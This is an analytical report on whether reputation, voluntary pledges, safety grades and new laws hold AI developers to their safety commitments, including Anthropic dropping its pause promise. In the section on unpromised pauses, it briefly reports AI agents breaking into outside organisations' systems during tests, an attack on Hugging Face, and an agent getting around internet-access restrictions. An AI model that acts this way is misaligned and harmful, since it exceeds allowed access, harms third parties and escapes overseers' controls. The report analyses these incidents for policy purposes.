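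AI developers rarely publish the figures needed to measure how a damaged reputation affects them, such as how many candidates turned down a job because of a company's safety record, or how much more the company had to pay those who accepted. Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits is plausible, but hard to check without these figures.

Employees also have less influence when every developer does the same thing, because someone who resigns in protest has no better developer to join. If companies automate much of their research, as the letter's signatories expect, they will need fewer researchers and have less reason to care what the remaining ones think.

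### The White House and Seoul promises

A written promise should make a company easier to hold to account, since outsiders can compare what it did with what it said. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) considered the commitments too vague to check directly and divided them into 30 specific actions. A company got one point for each action that its own public documents showed it had taken.

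The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company that guards its models well may prefer not to explain how. Apple also signed only in July 2024, and the study counted evidence only up to the end of that year. A high score doesn't show that a promise changed a company's behaviour either, because OpenAI might have tested its models without promising to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed as a result of a promise, which would help to show whether the promises had any effect.

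At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and four more joined them later. Only 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight included all three Chinese signatories (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Publishing a document is easier than holding back a product, so if the threat of embarrassment were strong, more of the eight would probably have published something.

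A company can also publish a framework and later weaken it. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to let outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it said only that it might show qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar changes at other companies and noted that companies often gave no reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had learned something or was lowering its standards. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, complained that companies could get good publicity from a promise without keeping it.

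### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, tries to make such failures more embarrassing by grading developers. The stated aim of its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is to create "reputational pressure". Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a survey of the companies.

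| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded twice, one improved and four got worse. Any pressure from the index was not enough to raise most of their grades within seven months. However, a grade can fall because the experts became stricter or because a company's models became more dangerous while its precautions stayed the same. No company scored better than D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very capable AI.

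Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. His evidence was that more than half of them had answered the survey, whereas few had shown interest at first. But three of the four that did not answer received an F, and the fourth a D−. So the pressure seems weakest on the companies with the lowest grades, although not answering may have lowered those grades.

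Several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI, and their views may have affected the results. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. It argues that customers can add their own safety controls to these models, and that outsiders can examine the models independently. A company that rejects the standard will not worry much about a bad grade.

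### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of this kind. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor reported that Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The policy had assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not mean that the risk was high. Governments had also been slower to act than it had hoped. And one company probably could not provide some of the safeguards it might later need, such as protection from the most capable state hackers, on its own. An executive added that it made little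 sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an exception in the small print let the company reduce its precautions if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

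Still, the promise had some effect while it was practical to keep. Anthropic says that it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply, and introduced a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but the safeguards exist, and the company kept them when it changed the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

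Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It has also committed to trying to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same. Williams and Freund came to think that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it would not keep. But they point out that releasing a dangerous model in breach of the old promise would have attracted much more criticism than releasing one with a report that admits the danger. In terms of the deterrence condition, replacing the promise reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by releasing a dangerous model.

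Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many of them thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Customers hardly seem to have noticed. Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February, and four days later Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States because of the dispute with the Pentagon.

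OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could therefore abandon its promise and still have the highest grade in the July index.

### Pauses that nobody had promised

Six months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

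After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

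Both companies were under intense scrutiny at the time, so concern for their reputations may have contributed. But they also had other reasons to stop:

- *Legal risk.* Breaking into other people's computers is a crime in many countries, and the victims can sue. A company that knows its agents have done this and carries on without better controls would find it much harder to call the next attack an accident.
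- *Security.* An agent that can get around network restrictions might also damage the developer's own systems or leak its secrets.
- *Safety.* Researchers who see a model behave in ways they did not expect may want to understand why before they make it more capable.

Reputation does not seem to have been the only cause, because in September OpenAI stopped the affected training run within hours, before the public knew about the incident. The wider pause is harder to explain, because OpenAI announced it at about the same time as it disclosed other attacks by its models. Publicity probably helped cautious people inside the company win the argument, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of other causes.

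The pauses were also limited. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, so neither the attack nor the criticism kept its most important product off the market for long. Its later decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice. Like the pauses, that decision followed problems the company had seen for itself, and no written promise required it.

### When the law backs a reviewer

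Companies made voluntary promises that have helped shape laws they now have to obey. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks to assess and reduce those risks, whether or not they have promised to.

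| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

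The European fines could be far larger. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, whereas it would earn the Californian maximum for one violation in about 26 minutes. A fine under SB 53 would therefore matter mainly because of the embarrassment and further investigation that came with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also points out that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

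SB 53 does not require a developer to hire outside evaluators or take their advice, but a large developer releasing a new model has to say how far outsiders were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An evaluator who has seen both the public and the private version of a risk report could help the state's attorney general show that the public one was misleading. The small gap METR found between Anthropic's two versions would surely not be enough to show this, but a larger one might be.

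European rules go further on outside review. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories are expected to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The European Commission can also demand information, carry out its own evaluations and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. An evaluator's warning could therefore lead to enforcement, but only if the Commission hears about it and decides to act.

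Reviewers inside a company need protection as well as someone to report to. Eight of the twelve safety frameworks in the study scored 10 percent or less on encouraging staff to speak up. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable.

SB 53 gives legal protection to some of these people, namely employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A developer cannot punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds for thinking that the danger is specific and substantial, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, and must tell the company's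 officers and directors about the reports at least every three months.

SB 53's protection does not extend to every employee, and the list of people they can report to does not include outside evaluators. A safety researcher who takes a warning to the attorney general has clearer protection than one who takes it to an evaluator such as METR. The OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October said the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators.
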